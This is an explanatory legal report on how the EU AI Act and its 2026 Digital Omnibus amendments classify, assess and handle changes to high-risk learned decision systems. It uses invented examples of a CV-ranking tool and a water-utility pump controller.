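# Regulating learned decision systems: audit, human override and certification under the EU AI Act and other laws

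## What learned decision systems are and how product law approaches them

A learned decision system is a computer program whose decisions or recommendations come from a model fitted to data rather than from hand-written rules. Banks use such programs to score credit applicants, hospitals to suggest drug doses, employers to sort job applications, and utilities to run pumps and valves. The main European Union law on these systems is the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). A second regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended it in July 2026.

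The Act is largely product law. The maker of a risky AI system must check it against legal requirements before selling it, much as older laws require of the makers of machines and toys. Much of the difficulty in applying the Act comes from this approach, because a learned system differs from a toy in ways that affect how it can be checked.

### How a system learns, and when it stops

A developer starts with a formula that contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a collection of past cases. A training algorithm changes the parameters step by step to bring the formula's outputs closer to the outcomes recorded in those cases. The developer then measures how well the trained formula does on cases kept out of training. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the Act's terms for the data used at each stage: training data for fitting the parameters, validation data for tuning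 the settings that training does not fit, and testing data for an independent evaluation before the system reaches the market.

Learned systems fall into three kinds, according to whether and how their parameters change after training. A frozen system keeps the parameters it had at the end of training. A system retrained at intervals gets new parameters when its developer trains it again on newer data and releases the result as a new version. An online-learning system updates its own parameters from the data it receives in use, without a new release and often without human involvement.

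The Act uses cruder terms, defining an AI system by its capacity to infer from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 excludes programs that only execute rules defined by people, so a filter that rejects every applicant without a driving licence falls outside the definition. The same recital includes some systems that never learned from data, such as those that reason from encoded expert knowledge. The definition also allows for "adaptiveness after deployment", which the recital explains as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. Online learning clearly fits that description. Periodic retraining by the developer fits it less well, and the same doubt arises under the legal test for changes.

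From here on, this report uses two invented examples. In the first, a software company sells employers a CV-ranking system. The system reads each application, predicts how well the applicant would do in the job and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The company retrains it every quarter on new hiring data from its customers. In the second, a city water utility commissions an engineering firm to build a learned controller, which is a learned decision system that repeatedly reads the state of a physical process and sets its actuators. Once a minute, the controller reads pressures, flows and tank levels and sets pump speeds and valve openings. Too little pressure leaves upper floors and fire hydrants dry, and too much bursts pipes. The utility is starting with a frozen version, but is also considering one that would learn online, adapting to leaks, seasons and new housing.

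### Why one check before sale is not enough

An engineer can study the drawings of a pressure vessel, load a sample until it fails, and expect the next thousand vessels to behave like the sample. The file that holds the CV-ranking system contains a very large number of parameters and no explicit rule for marking down applicants with career gaps. The system may still mark them down, and an engineer can't tell whether it does by reading the code. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives as one reason for the law that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether, for example, a hiring decision treated someone unfairly.

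That leaves testing, which yields only statistical knowledge. Suppose the company tries its system on 2,000 past applications and it misjudges 100 of them, an observed error rate p of 5 per cent. The usual formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), with n the number of cases, puts the true rate between about 4 and 6 per cent. That range holds only for applicants who resemble those in the test, and it can hide much greater uncertainty about particular groups. If the test included 50 applicants over sixty and the system misjudged two of them, the true error rate for that group could lie anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. Article 9(8) of the Act reflects the statistical nature of this evidence by requiring providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand.

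Opacity and statistical uncertainty affect all learned systems, including frozen ones. Change is a further problem that takes a different form in each kind of system. A frozen system stays the same while its surroundings change. If the utility's controller learned from consumption records that predate a new residential district, its performance may decline even though nobody has changed the software. Engineers use the term "drift" for such a shift in a system's inputs or in its performance on them.

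Retraining changes the model, so test results from April may not apply to the version the company releases in July. It also creates a feedback loop. Employers find out how well people perform only if they hire them, and the ranking heavily influences whom they hire, so each retraining uses data that the system's earlier outputs helped to select. Article 15(4) requires systems that continue to learn after they are placed on the market to be built so as to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

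Online learning is the hardest to reconcile with a check before sale, because the version the assessor tested may be gone within hours. Two copies of a pressure controller that were identical on delivery would differ after a month in two different cities. An assessor can still examine the learning procedure and the limits placed around it, but this provides a different kind of evidence from testing the finished product. The Digital Omnibus reflects this difference in a small way by including a separate entry, AIH 0205, for "AI systems that learn from their environment" in its list of codes for the competence of assessment bodies.

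### The European product-law model

European product law once relied on very detailed legislation. In 1985 the Community moved to a "New Approach", in which the law states essential requirements and leaves the details to standards (Deli-Vidács, *The Blue Guide*, Commission slides, 2024). The New Legislative Framework of 2008 made the system more coherent, and a 2019 regulation renewed the rules on market surveillance. The model covers goods such as machinery, toys, medical equipment, pressure equipment and drones. The Commission's handbook on the model, the Blue Guide, is not legally binding, but *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), from the accountancy institute ICAEW, calls it key to interpretation. ICAEW lists software updates among the reasons for the handbook's latest edition, so product lawyers were already dealing with goods that change after sale.

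The sequence begins with requirements stated as goals. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. A legislator could hardly set one figure for all such systems, since a tolerable error rate for ranking CVs has no bearing on a tolerable pressure drop at a hydrant.

Technical detail comes from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers need not use them, but once the Official Journal cites a standard, a system that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A provider who takes another route must document how it meets the requirements and carries the burden of persuading an authority. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the AI standards in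 May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. If standards fail to arrive, or deal insufficiently with fundamental rights, the Commission may adopt "common specifications" in their place. Engineers have much less experience writing standards for fair treatment in hiring than for the strength of a valve.

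The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows, before the system is marketed, that it meets the requirements. Sometimes a notified body, an outside organisation officially designated for the task, carries out the assessment. But for most of the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including recruitment, Article 43(2) prescribes internal control, which means that the provider assesses its own system.

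The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking to the system or, if that isn't possible, to its packaging or documents. The marking is the provider's own statement that the system complies, not an approval from a public authority. For the CV-ranking system, it would rest on the company's own assessment. The provider can then offer the system throughout the EU, because member states may not restrict AI systems further unless the Act explicitly authorises it.

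After sale, a system is subject to market surveillance. National authorities can require a provider to demonstrate conformity and to hand over documents and any logs it controls. A provider with reason to think its system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This last stage matters more for learned systems than for toys, because some failures cannot appear until the system is used on real applicants or during a real summer drought.

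A CE marking under the Act does not make every use of the system lawful, because data protection, employment and equality law still apply. The product-law model is also under revision. The Product Compliance Institute's *Public consultation on updating the New Legislative Framework and EU product rules* (2025) describes a Commission consultation that includes the rules on notified bodies.

### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

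Product law has to specify who is responsible for a product. Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. In the recruitment case, the software company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. The water utility is both, because it had the controller developed and puts it into service under its own name for its own use. The provider's duties therefore fall on the utility, although an engineering firm wrote the software. Organisations that commission a system for themselves can easily overlook this.

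The intended purpose is the use for which the provider intends the system, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in the instructions, the technical documentation and the sales material. If a company's brochure promises a tool for "all your staffing decisions" while its technical file describes only the ranking of applicants for office jobs, the brochure also counts towards the intended purpose. Nearly every requirement in the Act depends on this purpose, including which risks to consider, whom the data must represent and which thresholds to test against. If an employer uses applicant rankings to choose staff for redundancy, the provider's evidence does not cover that use.

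### The AI Act in outline

The Act has thirteen chapters and 113 articles, and its substantive rules fall into four groups. The first prohibits some practices; the Commission counts nine, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second permits high-risk systems on conditions, which apply from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the route by which a system becomes high-risk. The third imposes transparency duties on certain systems whatever their risk class. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, gives the examples of chatbots, which people may mistake for humans, and generators of synthetic images or text, whose output must carry a mark. The fourth covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own products.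 If the CV-ranking system ran on such a model, the model's maker would have duties separate from those of the software company. The Act sets almost no rules for other systems, apart from a mild duty on providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI.

For high-risk systems, the core of the Act is a set of seven articles that determine how the provider must build and document the system:

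- Article 9, risk management: identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat the exercise throughout the system's life.
- Article 10, data: use data sets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias.
- Article 11, technical documentation: before marketing, write a file from which an authority can judge compliance, and keep it up to date.
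- Article 12, record-keeping: build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- Article 13, information for deployers: supply instructions that give the system's purpose, accuracy, known limits and any changes planned in advance.
- Article 14, human oversight: design the system so that people can understand its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: reach an appropriate level of each, keep to it over the system's life, and declare the accuracy.

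The Omnibus describes the risks behind these articles as specific to AI, and its recital 37 lists several, including bias and "unpredictable model behaviour". The articles' wording may not be precise enough to control those risks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in Article 15. Without a finished standard, a provider could struggle to say what "appropriate" robustness means for a pump controller.

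### Audit, override and certification

Audit, override and certification are different forms of control, though people often use each word to mean control in general. In an audit, someone compares a system, its records or the organisation behind it with a set of criteria and reports what they find. In an override, a person disregards, reverses or stops what the system decides or does in a particular case, as when a recruiter interviews the applicant ranked ninetieth or an operator takes the pumps back under manual control. In certification, an outside body formally attests that a system meets stated requirements. Under Article 44 of the AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, unless a reassessment extends it.

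Audit, human override and certification help with different failures. A recruiter who sees one list at a time is unlikely to notice that the system ranks women slightly lower across ten thousand applications, but an auditor with the records can measure it. An audit report would come too late when a pressure sensor fails and a utility's pump controller starts to overfill a main. The utility then needs an operator who can stop the controller and a safe state in which to leave the pumps. A certificate issued two years earlier could confirm that the design provided for both, but it could not ensure that a trained operator was on duty.

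## Deciding whether a system is high-risk and which law applies

The AI Act's seven core articles, from risk management to cybersecurity, apply only to high-risk systems. Article 6 sets out which systems are high-risk, and the provider must apply it before putting a system on the market. Market surveillance authorities can re-examine the classification, order corrections and fine a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the requirements.

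The main guide to Article 6 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published it on 19 May, although the Act had set a deadline of 2 February, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article from a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. There was no sign of one by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Secure Privacy expects the authorities to start from them. The draft also predates the July 2026 amendments and no longer matches the law on several points.

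### The order of the questions

A provider can work through five questions in turn:

1. Is the software an AI system, and if so, does the Act leave its use permitted? Software outside the definition needs no further analysis, and a prohibited practice stays prohibited whatever its risk class.
2. Is the system a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the laws listed in Annex I, and does that law require a third party to assess the product? If both are true, the system is high-risk under Article 6(1).
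3. Does the intended purpose include one of the uses listed in Annex III? If so, the system is high-risk under Article 6(2), unless an exemption applies.
4. For a listed use only, does the system meet one of the conditions for exemption in Article 6(3), without profiling people?
5. For a product, does the relevant law stand in Section A or Section B of Annex I? The answer decides whether the provider works under the AI Act itself or under sector law.

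Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which a provider cannot settle with a disclaimer alone. In the draft, the European Commission considers that a system marketed as suitable for almost anything has high-risk uses among its purposes, unless the provider excludes them clearly and consistently in all its materials. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the product's advertising shows it sorting job applicants. Responsibility can also shift to an employer. Under Article 25(1), an employer who takes a general office assistant that was not high-risk and sets it up to score applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

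### The product route

Annex I lists product laws, including those on toys, lifts, machinery, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft. A system comes under Article 6(1) only if one of these laws covers it or the product it belongs to. The same laws determine which products need a third-party assessment, which is the second condition.

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards in full, and otherwise require a notified body to assess it. The European Commission counts such products as requiring third-party assessment, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the high-risk class by choosing the standards option. Under the amended Article 43(3), a high-risk classification does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body, but the manufacturer may assess itself only if it also applies standards or common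 specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Few manufacturers can use that option yet because most AI standards are still missing.

The July amendments narrowed the condition by adding Article 6(1c), under which a third-party assessment does not count if a law requires it solely for reasons other than health and safety, such as preventing interference with radio signals.

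An AI system that is part of a regulated product must be a safety component to be classed as high-risk on that basis. A system that is itself the regulated product, such as diagnostic software sold on its own, does not have to meet this condition. The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", and this definition applies even if the sector law defines the term differently.

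*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, kept both parts of the test but defined the first. A component now fulfils a safety function only where its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. According to recital 7, the old wording was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience and the like. Article 6(1b) reverses that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

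A gas boiler shows how the two tests for a safety component differ. The European Commission describes an AI system that optimises combustion in household gas appliances to save energy, which is not a safety function. The system is still a safety component if the appliance is built so that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A system that only learns when to heat the house is not a safety component, because its failure leads to cold rooms or higher bills.

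Instructions and sales materials establish what a system is for, while its architecture and an analysis of how it can fail establish whether it meets the second limb. The possible failures listed in the draft include wrong outputs, late outputs and drift, so a learned component can fail in the legal sense even when its software runs exactly as written. The danger from a failure must be more than theoretical.

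### The listed uses and their exemptions

Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses given under each area count. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

The CV-ranking system falls under that point. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces scores and a "top 5". Recruiters may override these results, but the tool is still high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. More generally, human involvement does not take a system out of Annex III, because it does not change the system's purpose or area of use. The draft treats human oversight as something the Act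 requires of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot cite it as a reason to classify a system as not high-risk.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that does no more than one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
- improve the result of a human activity already completed, such as polishing a drafted text;
- detect patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
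- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

The conditions describe systems that do not materially influence a decision, and the Commission reads them narrowly. Converting CVs to a common format or sorting degrees into standard categories may count as preparation, but attaching a suitability score does not. A company cannot avoid high-risk classification by selling the converter and the scorer as separate modules if customers are meant to use them together for recruitment, because the draft treats the combination as one system.

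The CV ranker cannot be exempted, because a system with a use listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work. Predicting how well an applicant would do in a job is clearly profiling, but sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions about them from it. The rule also applies when the people profiled are not the applicants. In another of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions might have been exempt, but is not because it also evaluates the recruiters who made them. The rule applies only to uses listed in Annex III, so it does not make a music service high-risk for profiling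 its listeners.

A provider who relies on an exemption must document the assessment before marketing the system and register the system in a public EU database. The European Commission expects the documentation to describe the intended purpose and the listed use, state which condition applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but dropped two of the items a provider must enter. The provider keeps the full assessment, which authorities can request. An employer buying a supposedly exempt tool can look it up in the database, and the draft encourages this.

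### Optimiser or safety component: the water controller

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether the utility's controller is high-risk under this point therefore depends on whether it is a safety component, and there are two serious readings.

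On the first, the software that runs the pumps is not a safety component. The utility wants to deliver water with less energy and less leakage, and recital 7 excludes systems intended solely for performance optimisation. Recital 55 of the original Act supports this reading. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, which fits an alarm much better than pump-control software. The European Commission builds on this idea in its chapter on critical infrastructure, where a system is a safety component only if it performs a protective function, and "optimisation-oriented" systems are excluded. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the result a narrow gateway.

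On the second reading, the controller meets the definition because its failure could leave hydrants dry during a fire or burst a main under a street. Either would endanger people, which is all the second limb of the definition requires. The word "notwithstanding" in Article 6(1b) confirms this, because it means the consequences of failure take priority over the exclusion for optimisers.

The second reading is better. Recitals help to interpret an article but cannot override it, and the Commission wrote its draft before the legislators adopted Article 6(1b). The exclusion for optimisers applies "for the purposes of this Regulation", so there is no obvious reason to limit its exception to products. The draft is also inconsistent on this point. It places a traffic-light control system in Annex III partly because of the consequences of failure, since a malfunction could cause accidents and block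 ambulances. Its chapter on products would also cover the boiler optimiser, which is in a very similar position to the controller.

The utility's case may not depend on this dispute. If a controller is specified to keep pressure between safe limits, one of its purposes is to prevent bursts, so it also fulfils a safety function under the first limb. To rely on the exclusion, a utility would have to show that its controller serves *solely* to optimise.

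Backup systems could change whether the controller is high-risk, because the Commission would take account of a backup that directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. For example, mechanical relief valves could cap the pressure, and a simple hard-wired circuit could start a reserve pump whenever the pressure falls too low. If these backups are independent of the controller, a fault in it would waste energy but endanger nobody. Relief valves alone would not be enough, because they don't prevent low pressure, which could leave a hydrant dry.

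The definition protects "persons or property", but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety, which leaves a gap for systems that endanger only property. An optimiser whose worst failure floods empty cellars meets the definition, but Article 6(1a) may exclude it and Article 6(1b) does not clearly include it again.

The draft adds a further condition, unrelated to the controller's design. The system is high-risk only if the member state has identified the entity using it as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. The Commission derives this condition from the Act's definition of critical infrastructure. A large city's utility may well have that status while a small town's may not, even though a burst main is equally dangerous in both places. The city utility knows its own status and can classify its controller accordingly,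 but a firm selling the same controller to many utilities may not know its customers' status, which can be confidential. The Commission suggests that such a firm may build to the high-risk requirements anyway or let customers demand compliance in their contracts.

None of the exemptions in Article 6(3) would apply to a controller that acts directly on pumps. If its failure can endanger people and the utility is a critical entity, the utility should plan to meet the high-risk requirements.

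### Section A, Section B and the move of machinery

Which rules apply to a high-risk product depends on where Annex I lists the relevant product law. If that law is in Section A, the AI Act's requirements apply directly and become part of the assessment that the product law already requires. The manufacturer can include AI risks in its existing risk and quality management. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt acts that lift particular AI Act duties where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection.

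If the sector law covering a product is listed in Section B, almost none of the AI Act applies directly. The European Parliament and Council limited it to Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 112 (which mostly amend other laws) and a new article on real-world testing. Three articles on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, also apply once the high-risk requirements have been incorporated into the sector law. A Section B system can therefore be "high-risk" under the Act while the requirements its maker must meet are in other laws.

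The European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026, citing the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation and the special nature of the sector. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules for high-risk systems and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and keep a level of protection consistent with the Act's. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

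The list of provisions to carry over in the move omits Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, so a factory using a learned robot may end up with fewer duties than an employer using a CV ranker. The Omnibus also has no fallback that would apply the AI Act's own requirements to machinery in the meantime if the Commission misses its date.

Aviation was in Section B from the start. The Omnibus amended seven articles of the basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it makes rules on AI safety components. This obligation is looser than the one for machinery.

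Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics may follow machinery into Section B. The Commission proposed this in December 2025 as part of a revision of device law, but the Omnibus did not make the change, and its recital 17 still lists both device regulations among the Section A laws. While the proposal is pending, a device maker planning for 2028 therefore has to prepare for the AI Act to apply directly.

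### Five systems classified

The table applies the tests to the two running examples and three products. The insulin algorithm reads a patient's glucose level and calculates a dose. It counts as a medical device in its own right, and software that guides treatment belongs to device classes that require assessment by a notified body. The robot's camera system stops the arm when it detects a person in the work cell, and the European Commission lists this as a safety function. The aircraft function is a learned system that helps avoid collisions.

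| System | Classification | Where the requirements come from | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranker | High-risk under Annex III, point 4(a); no exemption, because it profiles applicants | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Water controller | High-risk under Annex III, point 2, if its failure endangers people and, on the Commission's draft reading, the utility is a critical entity | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
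| Insulin-dosing algorithm | High-risk under Article 6(1), Annex I Section A | AI Act and medical device law, in one assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory robot with learned person detection | High-risk under Article 6(1), Annex I Section B, if machinery law requires third-party assessment | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added AI requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | High-risk under Article 6(1), Annex I Section B, where aviation law requires third-party assessment | Aviation law | Depends on future aviation rules |

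A small change in a system's purpose can move it to another row or out of the table. For example, a learned program that recommends films to airline passengers serves no safety function, and its failure endangers nobody. If a product under a Section A law also has a use listed in Annex III, the provider follows the product law's assessment procedure.

### When the duties begin

The Act applies in stages, and the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the most important ones. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, except for two new ones on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to begin on that date for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for products. The Omnibus delayed them by sixteen months for Annex III systems, to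 2 December 2027, and by twelve months for products, to 2 August 2028.

If a high-risk system was first sold or put into service before the high-risk rules begin, Article 111(2) applies the Act to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation extends this to other units of the same type and model. If the company lawfully sells one copy of its CV ranker before the relevant date, it can go on selling the same model to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. The May draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but the July text replaced that date.

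What counts as a change of design is unclear for learned systems. Under the recital, the grace period lasts while the design "remains unchanged", but only a *significant* change is then described as ending it. The CV ranker's quarterly retraining replaces the model's parameters but perhaps not its architecture, and whether that ends the grace period is unclear from both the article and the recital.

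Providers and deployers of existing systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems do not change. Whether a municipal water utility counts as a public authority may depend on how it is organised, so two cities with identical controllers could face different deadlines. The deadline for components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems, such as its border databases, is 31 December 2030.

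The legislators defended the delay in recitals 2 and 40, citing the late arrival of standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements, which made compliance more expensive than expected. The argument is reasonable, because providers without standards or guidelines have to guess how to comply, and have no authority to correct them if it hasn't been set up yet.

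In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advise on EU data protection law, raised concerns about postponing the core high-risk rules while AI was developing so quickly. They asked the legislators to keep the delay as short as possible. During the delay, job applicants keep their rights under data protection and equality law but go without the advance checks the Act was meant to add.

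Article 111(2) lets the harm from the sixteen-month postponement continue after the postponement ends. Each new model that reaches the market before December 2027 can stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its design does not change significantly, so providers have a strong reason to release their products before then. Late standards justify giving providers more time to comply, but not exempting a CV ranker first sold in November 2027 for years after the standards have arrived.

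## Planning, making and monitoring changes to a system that learns

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment whenever a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". The company would need four new assessments a year if every quarterly release of the CV ranker counted. If none did, the product could become very different from the version the company assessed. A water controller that learned online would change far faster than anyone could reassess it.

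### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system, made after the system has reached the market or entered service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

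It is hard to judge when a change "affects" compliance. A change is better read as affecting compliance when the earlier evidence no longer shows that the system complies. On this reading, an update that raises average accuracy could be a substantial modification if nobody has measured how it changed the ranking of older applicants. The word can't cover only changes that make a system non-compliant, because the provider would then have to correct or withdraw the system, and a new assessment could not approve it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page supports a broad reading, since the recital covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

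Article 43(4), reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* page, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer keeps using the system. A utility that makes such a change to its own controller therefore cannot avoid the assessment by arguing that it never sold the new version.

The same paragraph makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system, or to its performance, is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation under point 2(f) of Annex IV. Under that point, the provider must describe in detail the planned changes and the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant, so mentioning only "regular retraining" would not be enough.

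The exception clearly fits the online-learning controller. It fits the CV ranker less well, because Recital 128 describes learning after release as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", whereas the company's engineers retrain and release each version themselves. The company probably does not need the exception, because Article 3(23) already excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned, in any kind of system, and point 2(f) of Annex IV is not limited to systems that learn by themselves. It would be prudent to describe quarterly retraining in the detail that point 2(f) requires, so that the company can rely on either provision.

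For a retrained or online-learning system, the provisions lead to this sequence:

1. Establish what changed. If only the applicants or the city's demand for water changed, nobody has changed the AI system, and Article 43(4) does not apply. The provider must still correct a system that no longer meets the requirements.
2. Compare the present use with the intended purpose in the first assessment. If the change adds a use that the assessment did not cover, the system needs a new assessment.
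3. If the purpose is the same, look for the change in the technical documentation. If the provider described and assessed it in advance, and the result stays within the documented limits, no new assessment is necessary.
4. If the documentation does not cover the change, or the result falls outside the limits, find out whether the change affects compliance. If it does, the system needs a new assessment. If it does not, the provider should keep the evidence for that conclusion.

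The CV-ranking company can go through this sequence before each release, but a utility can't do so for every update of an online-learning controller. Its documentation therefore has to set limits that software can enforce, such as how fast the parameters may change and when the controller must return to an earlier state. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, notes that changes from online learning must stay within the limits of the risk assessment, because changes beyond them could create new risks. How useful such limits are depends on what engineers can prove about the controller.

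The definition of a substantial modification also matters for systems sold before the high-risk rules begin. Their grace period ends if their design changes significantly, and Recital 177 of the Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This helps answer whether retraining the CV ranker would end its grace period, but doesn't settle the question, because a system sold before December 2027 may never have had a conformity assessment in which its provider could have planned for changes.

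### Missing guidelines and the older product test

The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, but the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* page sets no deadline for them. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* page lists them among the guidance planned for 2026. There was still no sign of a draft in early December. Other items on the list are also running late. The template for the fundamental rights impact assessment came out as a draft on 16 November and is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

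The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page currently gives only a short answer. It says that an AI system's evolution has, in principle, no legal implications, but that providers of high-risk systems should anticipate it in their risk management.

The Commission's Blue Guide has a fuller test. As Schnurr summarises it, a modified product counts as new if it meets all three conditions: its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee; the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen; and someone makes the product available or puts it into service. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. When a new assessment is necessary, the manufacturer need not repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the change did not affect. If the same applies under the AI Act, which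 builds on this older concept, reassessing a retrained CV ranker would require new accuracy and bias tests but not entirely new documentation.

The Blue Guide test is narrower than the AI Act's. A change that only makes a product safer does not meet the Blue Guide test, whereas the AI Act's definition does not require an increase in risk. The word "hazard" also fits recruitment software poorly. If the software starts ranking women slightly lower, a machine-builder would hardly call that a new hazard, but it may well affect compliance with the Act's requirements on data and accuracy.

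Schnurr suggests that the Commission could borrow a method from its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The draft separates routine updates from substantial ones by whether they bring new or greater risks, and gives worked examples of each. The Commission has since issued practical guidance on the law (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

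### When the customer makes the change

A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. This rule, as worded on activeMind.legal's *Article 25* page, covers distributors, importers, deployers and any other third party. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, even if the software stays the same. An employer that becomes the provider takes on all the provider's obligations, including a new conformity assessment of software it did not write.

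The original company then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. In July 2026 the European Union specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. This duty does not apply if the original company clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The CV-ranking company can hardly rely on this exemption, because its system is already high-risk.

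Schnurr points out that the Act does not appear to require the customer to tell the original provider about a change. The CV-ranking company could keep sending quarterly updates to an employer whose altered copy is legally a different system with a different provider. The company's contracts should therefore require customers to notify it of any change outside the documented settings.

### Four changes to a recruitment tool

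Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department then uses the tool to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a function that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification, because it adds another listed use as well as unvalidated data and functions.

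Schnurr also describes four smaller changes and leaves each of them open. The last column of the table applies Article 3(23) to these facts.

| Change | What decides the matter | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, with no technical change | Whether wider use alone is a change to the system | Probably substantial, but open to argument |
| HR retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and performance may shift slightly between demographic groups | Whether the vendor planned for customers to retrain, with limits for each group | Not substantial within such limits; otherwise the retailer may become the provider |
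| HR adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Whether the vendor assessed that range of settings | Not substantial within the assessed range |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, with a marked effect on accuracy | Whether the first assessment covered this replacement and its effects | Probably substantial |

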